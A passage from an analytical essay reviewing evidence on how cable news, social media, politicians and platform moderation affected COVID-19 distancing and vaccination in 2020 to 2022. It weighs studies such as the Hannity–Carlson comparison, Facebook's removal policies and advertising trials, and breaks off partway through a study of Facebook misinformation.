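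The best figures by party come from a Berkeley survey analysed in *Partisan differences in health behaviors can impact respiratory disease dynamics* (2026), but they cover the first 13 months of the pandemic together and don't show the spring of 2020 separately. Among people who had been in contact with others, 65.6% of Democrats wore a mask, against 54.8% of Republicans and 53.8% of independents. Republicans also reported more contacts, 6.6 a day against 5.3 for Democrats and 5.7 for independents. Since independents wore masks about as often as Republicans, it may be as accurate to say that Democrats took up masks unusually readily as that Republicans rejected them. The figures are self-reported, and Democrats may have had more reason to exaggerate.

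### Two hosts on one channel

Fox News, the most watched American cable news channel, has a conservative and elderly audience. Comparing its viewers with those of other channels is difficult because people choose which channel to watch. *Opinions as Facts* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2022) avoided much of this problem by comparing two programmes on Fox. Sean Hannity and Tucker Carlson presented opinion shows in consecutive hours, and each had about four million viewers a night. An analysis of the shows' 2019 transcripts found that they covered similar subjects in similar ways.

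Carlson and Hannity covered the virus differently in early 2020. Carlson devoted much of his show on 28 January to it and kept warning about it through February. Hannity hardly mentioned it until the end of February, then played it down and accused Democrats of using it as a political weapon. By mid-March, after Trump had declared a national emergency, Hannity was taking it as seriously as Carlson. Carlson was not a reliable source in general. He later interviewed a virologist who baselessly alleged that the Chinese Communist Party had made the virus as a weapon, but a programme that broadcasts such a theory can still lead its viewers to take sensible precautions.

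The researchers first surveyed 1,045 Republican Fox viewers aged 55 or older. Compared with viewers of other Fox shows, Hannity's viewers began taking precautions four to five days later and Carlson's three to four days earlier. Most early changes were modest, such as washing hands more and avoiding large events. The survey could not rule out self-selection, since people who didn't want to worry about the virus may have preferred Hannity. Respondents also had to remember dates from weeks before.

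The researchers also found that counties where Hannity's audience relative to Carlson's was one standard deviation larger (a typical amount of variation between places) had 4% more COVID-19 deaths by 28 March and 9% more by 11 April. These figures adjust for many county characteristics, including Fox's local popularity.

To get closer to cause and effect, the researchers looked for differences in viewing that were unrelated to people's opinions of the two hosts. In some places more people have the television on during Hannity's hour because of when they eat or go to bed. Where Fox is popular, some of those extra viewers will end up watching Hannity. So the researchers multiplied the share of households watching other channels during his hour by Fox's share of the audience at other times in the evening. The product predicted how far Hannity outdrew Carlson in each area, and they used only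 that predicted part of the difference to estimate the effect on deaths. They also adjusted for late viewing and for Fox's popularity separately, so that neither could produce the result alone.

This method gave much larger effects. A one standard deviation increase in Hannity viewing was associated with 26% more deaths by 28 March, 38% more by 4 April and 33% more by 11 April, although the last estimate is only weakly significant. The timing supports a causal reading. The two shows differed most in mid-February, their viewers' behaviour differed most about two weeks later, and differences in cases and then deaths followed. A permanent difference between Hannity counties and Carlson counties would not easily produce gaps that rose and fell in that order.

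The estimate could still be wrong for several reasons. The method assumes that evening habits affect deaths only through the balance between these two shows. Hannity's viewers may also have stayed for Laura Ingraham, who came on next and was also dismissive of the virus, so the estimate may cover more than his show. The researchers tried a version that allowed for this. They also found no significant link between their predicted viewing and other features of a county, but the checks were too imprecise to rule out strong links with income or with the share of Black or Hispanic residents, all of which mattered for deaths in 2020. The country had recorded only about 2,000 deaths by 28 March, so a large percentage difference could be a small number of people. The researchers found little effect on staying home, at most 0.8 percentage points, and none they could distinguish from zero in a second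 set of phone data. If Hannity's show caused deaths, it did so mostly through crowded events and unwashed hands, which nobody measured county by county.

I would trust the direction of this result more than its size.

The estimated size of the effect depends on a few weeks of data and a good deal of modelling, but the survey, the simple comparison and the timing all suggest an effect in the same direction. An experiment in the same paper helps explain why opinion shows might matter. The researchers asked 1,000 regular viewers of Fox or its liberal rival MSNBC to guess a statistic, such as the unemployment rate or the number of COVID-19 cases, after choosing a television clip to help them. About 75% of Fox viewers and 60% of MSNBC viewers chose an opinion show over a news programme. Raising the prize for a correct guess from $10 to $100 made no difference.

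### Fox's place in the channel list

Comparing Hannity with Carlson doesn't show how Fox as a whole affected distancing. *The Persuasive Effect of Fox News* (Simonov, Sacher and colleagues, 2020) studied this using accidental differences in Fox's channel position, which varied widely across 2,536 local cable systems. Moving Fox up the channel list by one standard deviation raised its audience by about 12%. Its position was unrelated to the local traits that predicted distancing, to how much people stayed home in January and to the date of the first local case. The researchers then compared how much staying home had increased since January in places where Fox's position gave it more viewers and in places where it gave it fewer.

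Simonov and colleagues found that Fox News viewing had no effect on staying home in February. An effect appeared around 1 March, grew until the national emergency was declared and then held steady. In the working paper, a 10% larger Fox audience reduced the share of people staying home by 1.3 percentage points. The published version (2022) lowered that estimate to 0.76 points. By comparison, the share staying home rose by almost 20 points nationally between January and the start of April. The results for CNN and MSNBC were inconclusive.

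The researchers used viewing figures from 2015 because the 2020 sample was so small that it contained no Fox viewers in 71% of the areas it covered. This is defensible, since channel numbers rarely change, but it adds error. A more basic problem is that low channel numbers have been attracting viewers to Fox for years, so the effect may come from long-standing distrust of experts, or from people having become Republicans, rather than from anything a host said in March. Simonov and colleagues point out that the effect persisted after the White House endorsed distancing in mid-March, while several Fox hosts kept attacking distancing. Loyalty to Trump therefore can't fully explain the effect, but this doesn't show whether it came from years of watching Fox or from a few weeks.

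They did not study deaths, but Bursztyn and colleagues mention two other teams that did, using channel numbers. One found a statistically significant increase in deaths from watching Fox, and the other found an increase that was not statistically significant.

### Facebook friends and Canadian Twitter

The evidence on platforms from these months is weaker because researchers had few natural experiments on Facebook or Twitter. Bridgman and colleagues (2020), in *The causes and consequences of COVID-19 misperceptions*, searched 2.25 million Canadian tweets and 8,857 news articles for four false claims, including that COVID-19 was no worse than flu. The claims were more common on Twitter than in the news, where advice on hygiene and distancing was much more common. They also surveyed nearly 2,500 Canadians in early April. On scales from 0 to 1, people who used social media the most for political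 news scored 0.22 higher on false beliefs and 0.12 lower on distancing than people who used none. Heavy news users scored 0.12 lower on false beliefs and 0.28 higher on distancing.

Once the researchers accounted for false beliefs, the link between social media and distancing disappeared. They took this as evidence that social media reduced distancing by spreading false beliefs. But the link would also disappear if people who already doubted the official account both believed the false claims and preferred social media. The researchers did not know what any respondent had seen, and they said they could not make definite claims about causes.

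Northwestern University's *Social media contributes to misinformation about COVID-19* (2020) describes an August 2020 survey of 21,000 Americans in which 28% of Snapchat users and 23% of Instagram users believed false claims, compared with 11% of people who got their news from local television. The figure for Wikipedia users was 25%, but Wikipedia's volunteers policed their COVID-19 articles closely, so the site is unlikely to have been misleading a quarter of its readers. Self-selection, especially by age, could also account for much of the difference between social media users and local television viewers.

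The strongest study of a platform found the opposite effect. *Social Networks Shape Beliefs and Behavior* (Bailey, Johnston and colleagues, 2024) examined the phone locations of millions of American Facebook users and where their friends lived. In early April, close to 35% of users with many friends in hard-hit places stayed home on a given day, compared with less than 32% of users in the same postal areas with fewer such friends. The two groups had behaved alike before the pandemic.

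People with friends in New York or Seattle might have been more cautious anyway, so the researchers followed changes month by month. In March, people with friends in those cities cut back most. By June it was people with friends in Oklahoma, Texas and Arizona. Any hidden trait behind this pattern would have had to shift from one group to the other as the virus spread. The effect was similar at weekends, so it did not depend on who could work from home, and it held for friends more than 100 miles away. People with more exposed friends were also less likely to join Facebook groups that campaigned to reopen the economy.

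This evidence of a causal effect is about as strong as that from the television studies, but the cause is friendship rather than Facebook. Bailey and colleagues use Facebook friends as a stand-in for real-life friends, who could also have influenced each other by phone. Everyone in the comparison was on Facebook, so the study can't show how the platform's ranking of posts affected people or what would have happened without the platform. Bailey works for Meta, Facebook's owner, which also had a consulting agreement with the other researchers.

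### Politicians

Trump told Hannity on 2 February that the United States had "pretty much shut it down", and on 9 March he accused the news media and Democrats of inflaming the situation. A week later he asked Americans to avoid gatherings of more than ten people. In April he began urging states to reopen, and he promoted unproven treatments throughout the spring.

A Cornell University team led by Sarah Evanega tried to measure President Trump's part in spreading misinformation. They searched 38 million English-language articles in traditional media worldwide, according to the Cornell Alliance for Science's *Cornell study suggests President Trump played leading role*. More than 1.1 million, just under 3%, spread, amplified or reported on false claims about the pandemic. Nearly 38% of this "misinformation conversation" mentioned Trump (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2020). The most common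 theme was "miracle cures", with spikes after he promoted the drug hydroxychloroquine and after he wondered aloud in late April about using disinfectant inside the body. The team concluded that he was "likely the largest driver" of the infodemic (quoted in Medical Xpress, 2020).

The study measured press attention rather than harm. An article warning readers not to swallow disinfectant counted towards the total, and an American president would appear in a large share of pandemic news whatever he said. The study also left out social media, so it cannot show whether he mattered more than the platforms did. It does show that much of the false information people encountered came from the most prominent person in the country, through ordinary news coverage.

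Researchers in Canada read 33,124 tweets that members of parliament had posted between January and April and found none, from any party, that denied or downplayed the virus, according to a presentation posted by NISS, an American statistics institute. They also found broad agreement among Canadian voters about the pandemic and distancing. Canadians had the same platforms as Americans, and the false claims that Bridgman and colleagues counted were circulating among them, but no Canadian party leader dismissed the threat that spring. The two countries differ in other ways, including their television, so the comparison is only suggestive.

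### Dividing up the gap

A rough calculation suggests Fox could explain the whole gap in distancing between Republican and Democratic counties. If Republican counties distanced 14% less, and staying home rose by almost 20 percentage points nationally, the shortfall was a little under 3 points. On Simonov and colleagues' published estimate, a Fox audience less than 40% larger in Republican counties would be enough to produce that shortfall.

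But the calculation assumes that Fox has the same effect everywhere. Simonov and colleagues found that its place in the channel list made a large difference to how much people stayed home in the most Democratic areas, and little or none in the most Republican ones. People in strongly Republican places stayed home less wherever Fox was in the list. Television therefore probably explains part of the gap, and perhaps more of the behaviour of conservatives living among Democrats, but something else contributed where the gap was widest.

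Party leaders are the most likely cause of the gap. It opened in March, after Trump had spent weeks dismissing the threat, and was larger in May, after he had begun pressing states to reopen. It also kept growing in late March, when he was endorsing distancing, which suggests that people's first impressions lasted or that they were also listening to others in the party. No one has found a natural experiment that isolates Trump's influence, so the case for party leaders as the cause rests on timing and the comparison with Canada.

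There is no estimate of the platforms' influence during these months. They carried Trump's tweets and clips of Hannity to people who had not seen the originals, so some of the influence of politicians and television must have passed through them. The platforms' own effect, from ranking and from claims that started online, could have been anywhere from negligible to substantial. The Canadian evidence suggests it was not enough to divide a country along party lines when the parties agreed.

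## What platforms did about false claims, 2020 to 2022

Nobody knew in 2020 how much platforms were affecting people's behaviour, but the companies running them faced growing pressure to act. They began by showing users official advice, then put warnings on false posts and ranked them lower, and finally deleted posts and banned accounts. Health agencies and researchers also ran adverts on the same platforms encouraging people to follow official advice. Because they could choose at random who saw the adverts, their trials are some of the best evidence from the pandemic on whether a platform can change behaviour.

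### From information panels to bans

By mid-April 2020 Facebook had used an information centre and pop-up messages to direct more than 2 billion people to WHO and other health authorities, and about one in six clicked through, according to *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020). The figures are the company's own, as Guy Rosen was the Facebook vice-president responsible for these policies.

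Facebook also worked with more than 60 fact-checking organisations. When one of them rated a post false, Facebook attached a warning and ranked the post lower in people's feeds. Software then looked for copies of the post. Posts or links that a platform's fact-checkers have marked as false or misleading are usually called flagged content. In March 2020, about 4,000 fact-checking articles led to warnings on about 40 million posts, or about 10,000 per article. This let a few fact-checkers cover a huge platform, but it also meant that one mistaken rating could affect thousands of posts. Rosen wrote that 95% of the time people who saw a warning did not go on to view the post. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many would have opened the post if there had been no warning.

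Facebook deleted posts if it thought they could lead to imminent physical harm, such as claims that drinking bleach cured COVID-19. In December 2020 it started deleting false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, and on 8 February 2021 it extended the rule to vaccines in general. From then on it could also remove pages, groups and accounts that repeatedly shared such claims. YouTube had begun deleting vaccine misinformation in October 2020. Twitter followed in December, and in March 2021 it introduced a system that banned accounts after five strikes. It stopped enforcing these rules in November 2022, a few weeks after Elon Musk bought the company.

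### Who decided what was false

Facebook, whose parent company became Meta in October 2021, relied on health agencies to identify false claims. According to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on the Removal of COVID-19 Misinformation*, during a health emergency the company removed claims that public health authorities had concluded were false and likely to contribute directly to a risk of imminent physical harm. With billions of users and few epidemiologists, the company could hardly have judged every claim itself, but the test was difficult to apply to claims that were disputed or only indirectly dangerous.

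In an early failure, Facebook deleted a French post that said a cure for COVID-19 existed and criticised the national drug regulator for refusing to authorise it. In January 2021 the Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that the company funds to review its moderation, overturned the decision. It reasoned that the post criticised government policy and was unlikely to cause imminent harm, because people in France could not get the supposed cure without a prescription.

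The best-known failure came a few weeks later, on 8 February 2021, when Facebook consulted WHO and other health organisations and published a list of banned claims that included "COVID-19 is man-made or manufactured". Scientists had not settled where the virus came from. In March a joint team of WHO and Chinese experts judged a laboratory accident extremely unlikely, but Tedros said the same day that the possibility needed further investigation. In May, 18 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that investigators should take the possibility seriously until they had enough data. Facebook dropped the ban on 26 May, citing "ongoing investigations", as President Joe Biden announced that he had ordered aides to look into the virus's origin, according to Reuters' *Facebook no longer banning posts calling coronavirus 'man-made'* (2021).

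The claim should have failed both parts of Facebook's test. No authority had shown it to be false, and believing that the virus came from a laboratory does not put anyone in imminent danger the way drinking bleach does. Facebook could have argued that the claim often came with stories about biological weapons or made people suspicious of vaccines, but it could have banned those stories separately. The wording also fit the debate poorly. News reports often treated a laboratory accident and a "man-made" virus as the same idea, but a virus that researchers collected from bats and accidentally released would not be man-made. Facebook's published totals do not separate removals by claim, so it is unclear how many posts about a possible accident moderators deleted during the three and a half months of the ban.

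Any rule based on health agencies' guidance will include their mistakes. Before the CDC reversed its advice on masks, for example, a post urging everyone to wear one would have contradicted official guidance.

In June 2022 Meta (2022) asked the Oversight Board whether to keep deleting COVID-19 misinformation or go back to labeling it and ranking it lower. Ten months later, the Board's *Policy advisory opinion 2022-01, Removal of COVID-19 misinformation* (2023) advised Meta to keep deleting such posts for as long as WHO's emergency lasted, because Meta insisted on one policy for the whole world. According to Tech Policy Press, the Board also recommended reviewing the 80 claims Meta was removing to see which could still do harm. WHO ended the emergency about two weeks after the opinion, and Meta then relaxed its rules.

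### The dispute of July 2021

By July 2021 vaccination in the United States had slowed, and the Biden administration blamed platforms for part of the problem. On 15 July the Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, called health misinformation a threat to public health. The next day a reporter asked Biden for his message to platforms like Facebook, and he answered, "They're killing people." Three days later he said he had meant a group of 12 prominent anti-vaccine activists (Mantas, 2021, *The argument over content moderation is 'missing context'*). His press secretary also said the White House was pointing out problematic posts to Facebook, which later became part of a legal and political fight over censorship.

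Facebook replied the day after Biden's remark. In *Moving Past the Finger Pointing*, Rosen (2021) wrote that 85% of the platform's American users had received or wanted a COVID-19 vaccine, up from January. Biden had aimed to vaccinate 70% of Americans by 4 July, and Rosen wrote that "Facebook is not the reason this goal was missed". He added that Britain and Canada, where a similar share of people used Facebook, had already vaccinated more than 70% of those eligible. By then Facebook had deleted over 18 million pieces of COVID-19 misinformation and labelled more than 167 million.

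The 85% figure was weaker evidence than it looked. It came from a very large survey that Carnegie Mellon University ran with Facebook's support, and it combined people who had taken the vaccine with people who said they would. The statistician Valerie Bradley and colleagues later compared the survey with official records and found that in May 2021 it had overstated the share of American adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points, probably because the people who answered were not typical. Rising acceptance also did not show that Facebook was harmless, since acceptance might have risen faster without it. The comparison with Britain and Canada was a better argument because it suggests that heavy use of Facebook is not enough to stop a vaccination campaign, though it does not show whether Facebook made things worse in a country where the parties were already divided.

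Biden had no estimate of the harm either. Most Americans dying of COVID-19 were unvaccinated, but nobody had measured how many had refused the vaccine because of something they saw on Facebook. Researchers later measured this for vaccine-skeptical content. In October 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released internal documents indicating that the company knew the problem was bigger than it had admitted, according to Tech Policy Press.

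### Whether removal reduced engagement

Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023), in *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, tested whether Facebook's removals worked. On 15 November 2020, just before Facebook took down one of its largest anti-vaccine pages, they used CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool for searching public posts, to identify 216 pages and 100 groups that mainly discussed vaccines. Only administrators can post on a page, while any member can post in a group. Of the pages, 114 opposed vaccination and 102 supported it, while 92 of the groups opposed it and 8 supported it.

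The researchers used a comparative interrupted time-series design. They fitted a statistical model to a year of weekly figures from before the removals and projected it to February 2022 to estimate what would have happened without the new policy. They then compared the real figures with the projection. They did the same for pro-vaccine pages and groups to account for events that affected both sides, such as the arrival of the vaccines.

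Anti-vaccine pages published 49% as many posts as the model projected, and pro-vaccine pages 72%. Posting by anti-vaccine pages therefore fell by about a third relative to pro-vaccine pages (a ratio of 0.68). Anti-vaccine groups published 32% as many posts as projected. However, the model had projected growth, so anti-vaccine pages still posted about as often per month as in the previous year, and anti-vaccine groups slightly more often.

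Engagement (likes, other reactions, comments and shares) did not clearly fall. In anti-vaccine groups it was 33% above the projection, although this was not significantly different from the change in pro-vaccine groups. On anti-vaccine pages it was 27% below, but the confidence interval ran from 72% below to 90% above, so the page data could reflect either a very successful policy or a useless one. The evidence from groups is stronger, and engagement was also at about its old level in a second sample of anti-vaccine groups, drawn in July 2021.

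Facebook's removals also affected pages that supported vaccination. By February 2022, 37 of the 114 anti-vaccine pages were gone, as were 12 of the 102 pro-vaccine pages, though some of the 12 may have closed for other reasons. On the anti-vaccine pages that remained, a larger share of posts alleged severe reactions to the COVID-19 vaccines or promoted alternative medicine. Links to Rumble, BitChute and Gab, which had looser rules, became about three times as common.

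Broniatowski and colleagues explain the results by the way Facebook is built, which gives people several routes to the same material:

- Pages link to other pages. Such links between anti-vaccine pages fell to 30% of the projected level, but people could still get from one surviving page to another.
- Pages and groups often post the same link within seconds of each other, so copies survive if moderators delete one. This also became less common, and the network broke into separate pieces, but new groups soon reconnected them.
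- The news feed promotes posts that attract reactions. Facebook stopped counting angry reactions in September 2020, and afterwards anti-vaccine posts drew fewer of them and more of other kinds.

The researchers interpret the change in reactions as users getting around the new ranking rule, but it might also have happened because more posts were about hospitalisation and death, which people may find sad rather than infuriating. The first two routes are better evidence. The researchers' simulation matched the data best when they assumed that removals sent people to the remaining pages and groups instead of reducing their interest.

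The study's main weakness is its projection. Interest in vaccines surged when they became available, so engagement with anti-vaccine content might have risen much further without the removals. The pro-vaccine comparison accounts for this only if both audiences would have responded in the same way, and there were just eight pro-vaccine groups. The researchers also could not see private groups and had no data on vaccination, and engagement is an imperfect measure of exposure. It is reasonable to conclude that Facebook failed to produce a large, lasting fall in public engagement, but not that the removals were useless.

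Twitter's results looked worse. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to more than 400 million tweets. The most prominent American vaccine skeptics accounted for a smaller share of tweets after the removals began, but the share from all vaccine-skeptical communities combined rose from about 25% to about 60% by the end of 2022. These communities also got more retweets per follower. The researchers think Twitter is even harder to moderate than Facebook because any account can retweet any other. Part of the increase in share may have come from other people losing interest in the subject once they were vaccinated.

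### Advertising as a remedy

Before Thanksgiving and Christmas 2020, doctors and nurses recorded 20-second videos asking people to stay home. Breza, Stanford and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel*, showed the videos as Facebook adverts in randomly chosen postal areas of 13 states. They covered three-quarters of the postal areas in some counties and a quarter in others, so that they could compare travel between the two groups. The adverts reached about 12 million people before Thanksgiving and 23 million before Christmas.

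In the three days before each holiday, people in high-coverage counties cut the distance they travelled by about 1 percentage point more than people in low-coverage counties, but they were no more likely to stay home on the holiday itself. In the two weeks beginning five days after each holiday, postal areas that received the videos had 3.5% fewer recorded infections than areas that did not (confidence interval 0.7% to 6.2%). The two groups of areas had not differed beforehand.

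The effect on infections is surprisingly large for such a small change in travel, especially since people watched at least 15 seconds of the video less than 2% of the time it appeared. The researchers think long trips that mix households may matter more than local outings. The true effect could also be near the bottom of the range. The researchers found no sign that the videos were less effective in Republican counties, but they had dropped 60 rural, strongly pro-Trump counties from the Christmas campaign after the Thanksgiving campaign drew some hostile comments.

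Persuading people to take a vaccine was harder. *Digital public health interventions at scale* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2023) pooled 819 randomised experiments from 376 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram. The campaigns ran between December 2020 and November 2021, cost $39.4 million and reached 2.1 billion people. In each experiment, Meta withheld the adverts from a random group of users and later asked both groups a survey question, such as whether vaccines were safe. The adverts raised the share of favourable answers by 0.55 percentage points from a baseline of 55.7%, or about one person in 180, at a cost of $3.41 for each person influenced.

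Few of the experiments would have been convincing alone. Only 99 of the 819 produced a statistically significant result at the 10% level, when chance would have produced about 82. The pooled estimate is much more reliable, and it includes nearly every such experiment on the two platforms, not just published successes. But people could count as "influenced" just by knowing where to get the vaccine, the measure that improved most, by 1.23 points. The adverts had no detectable average effect on willingness to take the vaccine.

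Athey and colleagues also estimated a cost of $5.68 per additional vaccination. They assumed that each one-point change in survey answers would raise uptake by about 0.6 points, as differences between American counties suggested. That assumption is doubtful because counties where people are more favourable to vaccines differ in many other ways.

Two other teams directly tested effects on vaccine uptake. Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, made a 27-second YouTube advert from news clips in which Trump recommended the vaccine on Fox News. They reasoned that Republicans would listen to him. In their survey of unvaccinated Republicans in August and September 2021, 40% had a great deal of confidence in Trump's advice about the vaccine, compared with 23% for their own doctor's advice. In October they spent just under $100,000 showing the advert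 in 1,014 counties, chosen at random from those where less than half the population had been vaccinated.

Counties that received the advert recorded an estimated 103 more first doses on average than they otherwise would have. That is about 104,000 doses in total, at roughly $1 each. By comparison, two estimates put the cost of Ohio's vaccine lottery at $49 and $68 per additional vaccination. But the advert's result is fragile. Its p-value was 0.097 on a test for an increase only, so chance could easily have produced it. When the researchers gave larger counties more weight, the effect was no longer significant even on that test. The estimate also looks too big. The advert reached 6 million people, so about one viewer in 58 would have had to get the vaccine because of it, which is about three times the rate at which Athey's adverts changed a survey answer.

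*The impact of large-scale social media advertising campaigns on COVID-19 vaccination*, by Ho, Breza and colleagues, reports two larger trials from the winter of 2021–22, which used advertising donated by Facebook. Doctors and nurses answered common questions about the vaccines in short videos, which reached 17.8 million people in the United States and 11.5 million in France. Other versions asked viewers to encourage their friends. None of the videos increased vaccination in either country. In the American trial, the researchers could rule out that the direct videos raised a county's vaccination rate by more than 0.13 percentage points. Two months earlier, Larsen's team had estimated an increase of 0.57 points from its advert.

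Timing probably explains some of the difference. Before Thanksgiving 2020, the videos asked people for one modest sacrifice when many had not decided what to do. By the winter of 2021–22, nearly everyone in both countries had been able to get a vaccine for months, and France had already restricted people who refused. Ho and colleagues suggest that few undecided people remained. They add that the Omicron variant, then spreading, was milder and better at infecting vaccinated people, so the vaccine may have seemed less worthwhile. Poor reach is an unlikely explanation, because a larger share of viewers watched the vaccine videos than had watched the holiday ones.

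The best messenger also changed over time. *Endorsements vs. information* found in an October 2020 experiment, before any vaccine was available, that Trump's endorsement lowered Americans' intention to get vaccinated by 9 percentage points on average. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, raised it by 5.5 points. A year later, most of the remaining unvaccinated adults were Republicans, for whom Trump was a more promising choice. His advert may therefore have worked better than the doctors' videos, but the uncertainty in Larsen's estimate could account for the whole gap.

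Campaigns elsewhere also changed attitudes more easily than vaccine uptake. *Persuasive COVID-19 vaccination campaigns on Facebook and nationwide vaccination coverage* reports that UNICEF adverts reached more than 110 million Facebook users in Ukraine, India and Pakistan but did not raise vaccination coverage in Ukraine. *Randomised experimental evaluation of a social media campaign to promote COVID-19 vaccination* reports that a campaign in Nigeria reduced hesitancy, but the increase in vaccination was not statistically significant. The adverts do not seem to have made health agencies more trusted either. In 59 of the experiments that Athey and colleagues pooled, the survey asked whether the advertiser was a trustworthy source of COVID-19 information, and on average the adverts had no detectable effect on the answers.

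## How much online content reduced vaccination, 2020 to 2024

Pro-vaccine adverts on Facebook and YouTube barely raised vaccination rates, even when they reached millions of people. False claims might still have done damage, since it may be easier to frighten people about an injection than to reassure them. Between 2021 and 2024, several teams estimated how much such claims reduced vaccination, and their results range from no detectable effect to about 3 million lost vaccinations in the United States. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they measured. Some asked people about their intentions straight after showing them a headline, while others compared tweets with vaccination records across counties.

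### A trial before the vaccines

*Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent* (Loomba, de Figueiredo and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomised trial in Britain and the United States in September 2020, about three months before regulators there authorised a vaccine. In each country, 3,000 people saw misinformation that had circulated widely on social media that summer, and 1,000 saw factual information about a vaccine. Participants said how likely they were to accept a vaccine, from "definitely" to "definitely not", with two unsure answers in between.

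*Exposure to misinformation could make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine*, Dunning's summary from Imperial College London, reports that before seeing any posts, 54.1% of British participants and 42.5% of Americans said they would definitely accept a vaccine. Compared with factual information, misinformation lowered that share by 6.2 percentage points in Britain (interval 3.9 to 8.5) and 6.4 points in the United States (4.0 to 8.8). Posts that sounded scientific were most strongly associated with a fall.

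These figures mean that about 6% of participants left the "definitely" group, not that 6% decided against vaccination. That was about one in nine of the British participants who had been certain, and one in seven of the Americans. Someone who moved to "unsure, but leaning towards yes" counts the same as someone who decided to refuse. About 30% of people in both countries were already leaning towards yes, and many people who lean towards a vaccine end up taking it.

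The trial also made participants look at five false posts in a row, whereas in a feed they might have scrolled past all five or never come across them. After each post they answered several questions, including whether it made them less inclined to take a vaccine. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) argues that the repeated questions may have produced part of the effect. Heidi Larson, who led the trial, acknowledged that it could not replicate a real platform.

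The vaccine in the trial was also hypothetical. About 81% of Americans eventually took at least one dose, nearly twice the share who had said in September 2020 that they would "definitely" get vaccinated. The trial is good evidence that false posts can weaken people's stated intentions for a few minutes, but it does little to show how many people later refused a vaccine.

### Facebook readers and Twitter counties

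Northwestern University's *Is Facebook ‘Killing Us’?* reports a survey of 20,669 people that researchers from four American universities ran between 9 June and 7 July 2021, shortly before Biden accused platforms of killing people. Of those who got news about COVID-19 on Facebook, 61% said they had taken a vaccine, against 71% of those who did not. The figure was 47% among people who relied on Facebook alone and 87% among people who used several other sources but not Facebook.

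That last gap, of 40 points, compares people who have one source of news with people who have several, and the two groups probably differ in how closely they follow the news and how much they trust it. A gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, race, education and where people lived, but those adjustments would not remove the effect of earlier distrust. Only 37% of people who relied on Facebook alone trusted the mainstream media, compared with 47% of other respondents. Self-selection could therefore explain much of the gap. James Druckman, one of the researchers, said the team could not claim that Facebook caused hesitancy, but that it seemed "like a place where such people gather". People who got their COVID-19 news from Facebook were less likely to have taken a vaccine than people who got it from Fox News, according to Rutgers University's *Facebook News Consumers Less Likely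 to Be Vaccinated, Survey Finds*.

Pierri, Perry and colleagues (2022), in *Online misinformation is linked to early COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy and refusal*, looked for a similar pattern across states and counties. They collected 55 million tweets about vaccines from January to March 2021 and determined the locations of about 1.67 million of the people who posted them. For each place, they calculated the share of vaccine tweets that linked to low-credibility websites. One of the most linked sites belonged to Children's Health Defense, the anti-vaccine group that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. chaired.

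Pierri and colleagues found that states with more misinformation had lower daily vaccination rates (a correlation of −0.49) and more people who said they would not take a vaccine. The relationship held after adjusting for the Republican vote and other local characteristics. Their model predicted that uptake would be about 20% lower in the most misinformed state than in the least. Across 548 counties, the link between misinformation and hesitancy was strongest in Democratic ones. At high levels of misinformation, roughly 30% of residents were hesitant in both Democratic and Republican counties. Pierri and colleagues suggest that hesitancy in Republican counties had already reached its upper limit, which would mean online claims could add little there.

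A Granger test can help show which came first. It checks whether data on past misinformation improve a forecast of hesitancy made from past hesitancy alone. Misinformation in a county helped forecast hesitancy there two to six days later. This is some evidence that the tweets weren't simply a result of hesitancy, but a third event could have caused both. For example, a news report of a death after vaccination might set off tweets within hours and change survey answers within days.

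The study has other weaknesses. It measured what people posted, not what their neighbours saw, and county averages cannot show that the people who saw the tweets were the ones who refused vaccination. The hesitancy figures came from the same Carnegie Mellon survey that overstated vaccination by 17 points in May 2021, although an error of similar size everywhere would have little effect on comparisons between counties. Pierri and colleagues say that their analysis does not demonstrate a causal relationship.

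### Experiments during the rollout

In June 2021, De Saint Laurent and colleagues ran experiments with people who had not taken a vaccine although one now existed. In the first, 1,269 people from six mainly English-speaking countries each saw three headlines. One group saw two true, neutral headlines and one the researchers had invented to discourage vaccination, such as a story that a former Pfizer employee had died in a suspicious crash just before revealing side effects. Another group saw an invented headline in favour of vaccination, and a control group saw only neutral ones. The false headlines had no detectable effect on people's intention to take a vaccine.

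A second experiment, which used true headlines for and against vaccination, also found no effect. In a third, some people saw the same false headline more than once. Repetition made the anti-vaccine headlines seem more accurate, but the people who believed them more were no less willing to take the vaccine. In the first and third experiments combined, people who had seen false headlines of either kind were slightly more willing than the control group (4.86 versus 4.71 on a seven-point scale).

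The researchers suggest that a headline that could help form an opinion in 2020 could not change one in 2021 because most people had made up their minds by then. They also think a claim may matter more coming from a friend than from strangers running an experiment.

But the experiments were too small to detect a small effect. Allen, Watts and Rand later found that one false item lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points, which is a shift of less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale. Each group in de Saint Laurent's experiments had only a few hundred people. Those experiments count against a large effect from a single headline but are compatible with a small one, which can still add up across a platform as big as Facebook.

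### The Facebook estimate

Allen, Watts and Rand published their study in *Science* in May 2024. It began with two experiments on Americans, which VaccineNation, a vaccine industry site, describes in detail. The 1.5-point figure comes from the first, in which 8,603 people each saw either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. The effect did not differ significantly by party, age, sex or prior intentions, but it varied a lot between items, and some false claims had little effect on anyone.

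The second experiment, with 10,122 participants, tested 90 vaccine articles that were widely shared on Facebook. Separate raters judged how surprising, plausible, familiar and politically slanted each headline was, and whether it suggested that the vaccine was good or bad for a person's health. Only the suggested health effect consistently predicted whether a headline would lower intentions to get vaccinated. Whether the source was mainstream or disreputable made no significant difference. False headlines lowered intentions more on average, but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for how harmful each headline made the vaccine sound.

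The researchers predicted the effects of 13,206 links published in the first three months of 2021, each of which users had publicly shared more than 100 times. They weighted each prediction by the link's views.

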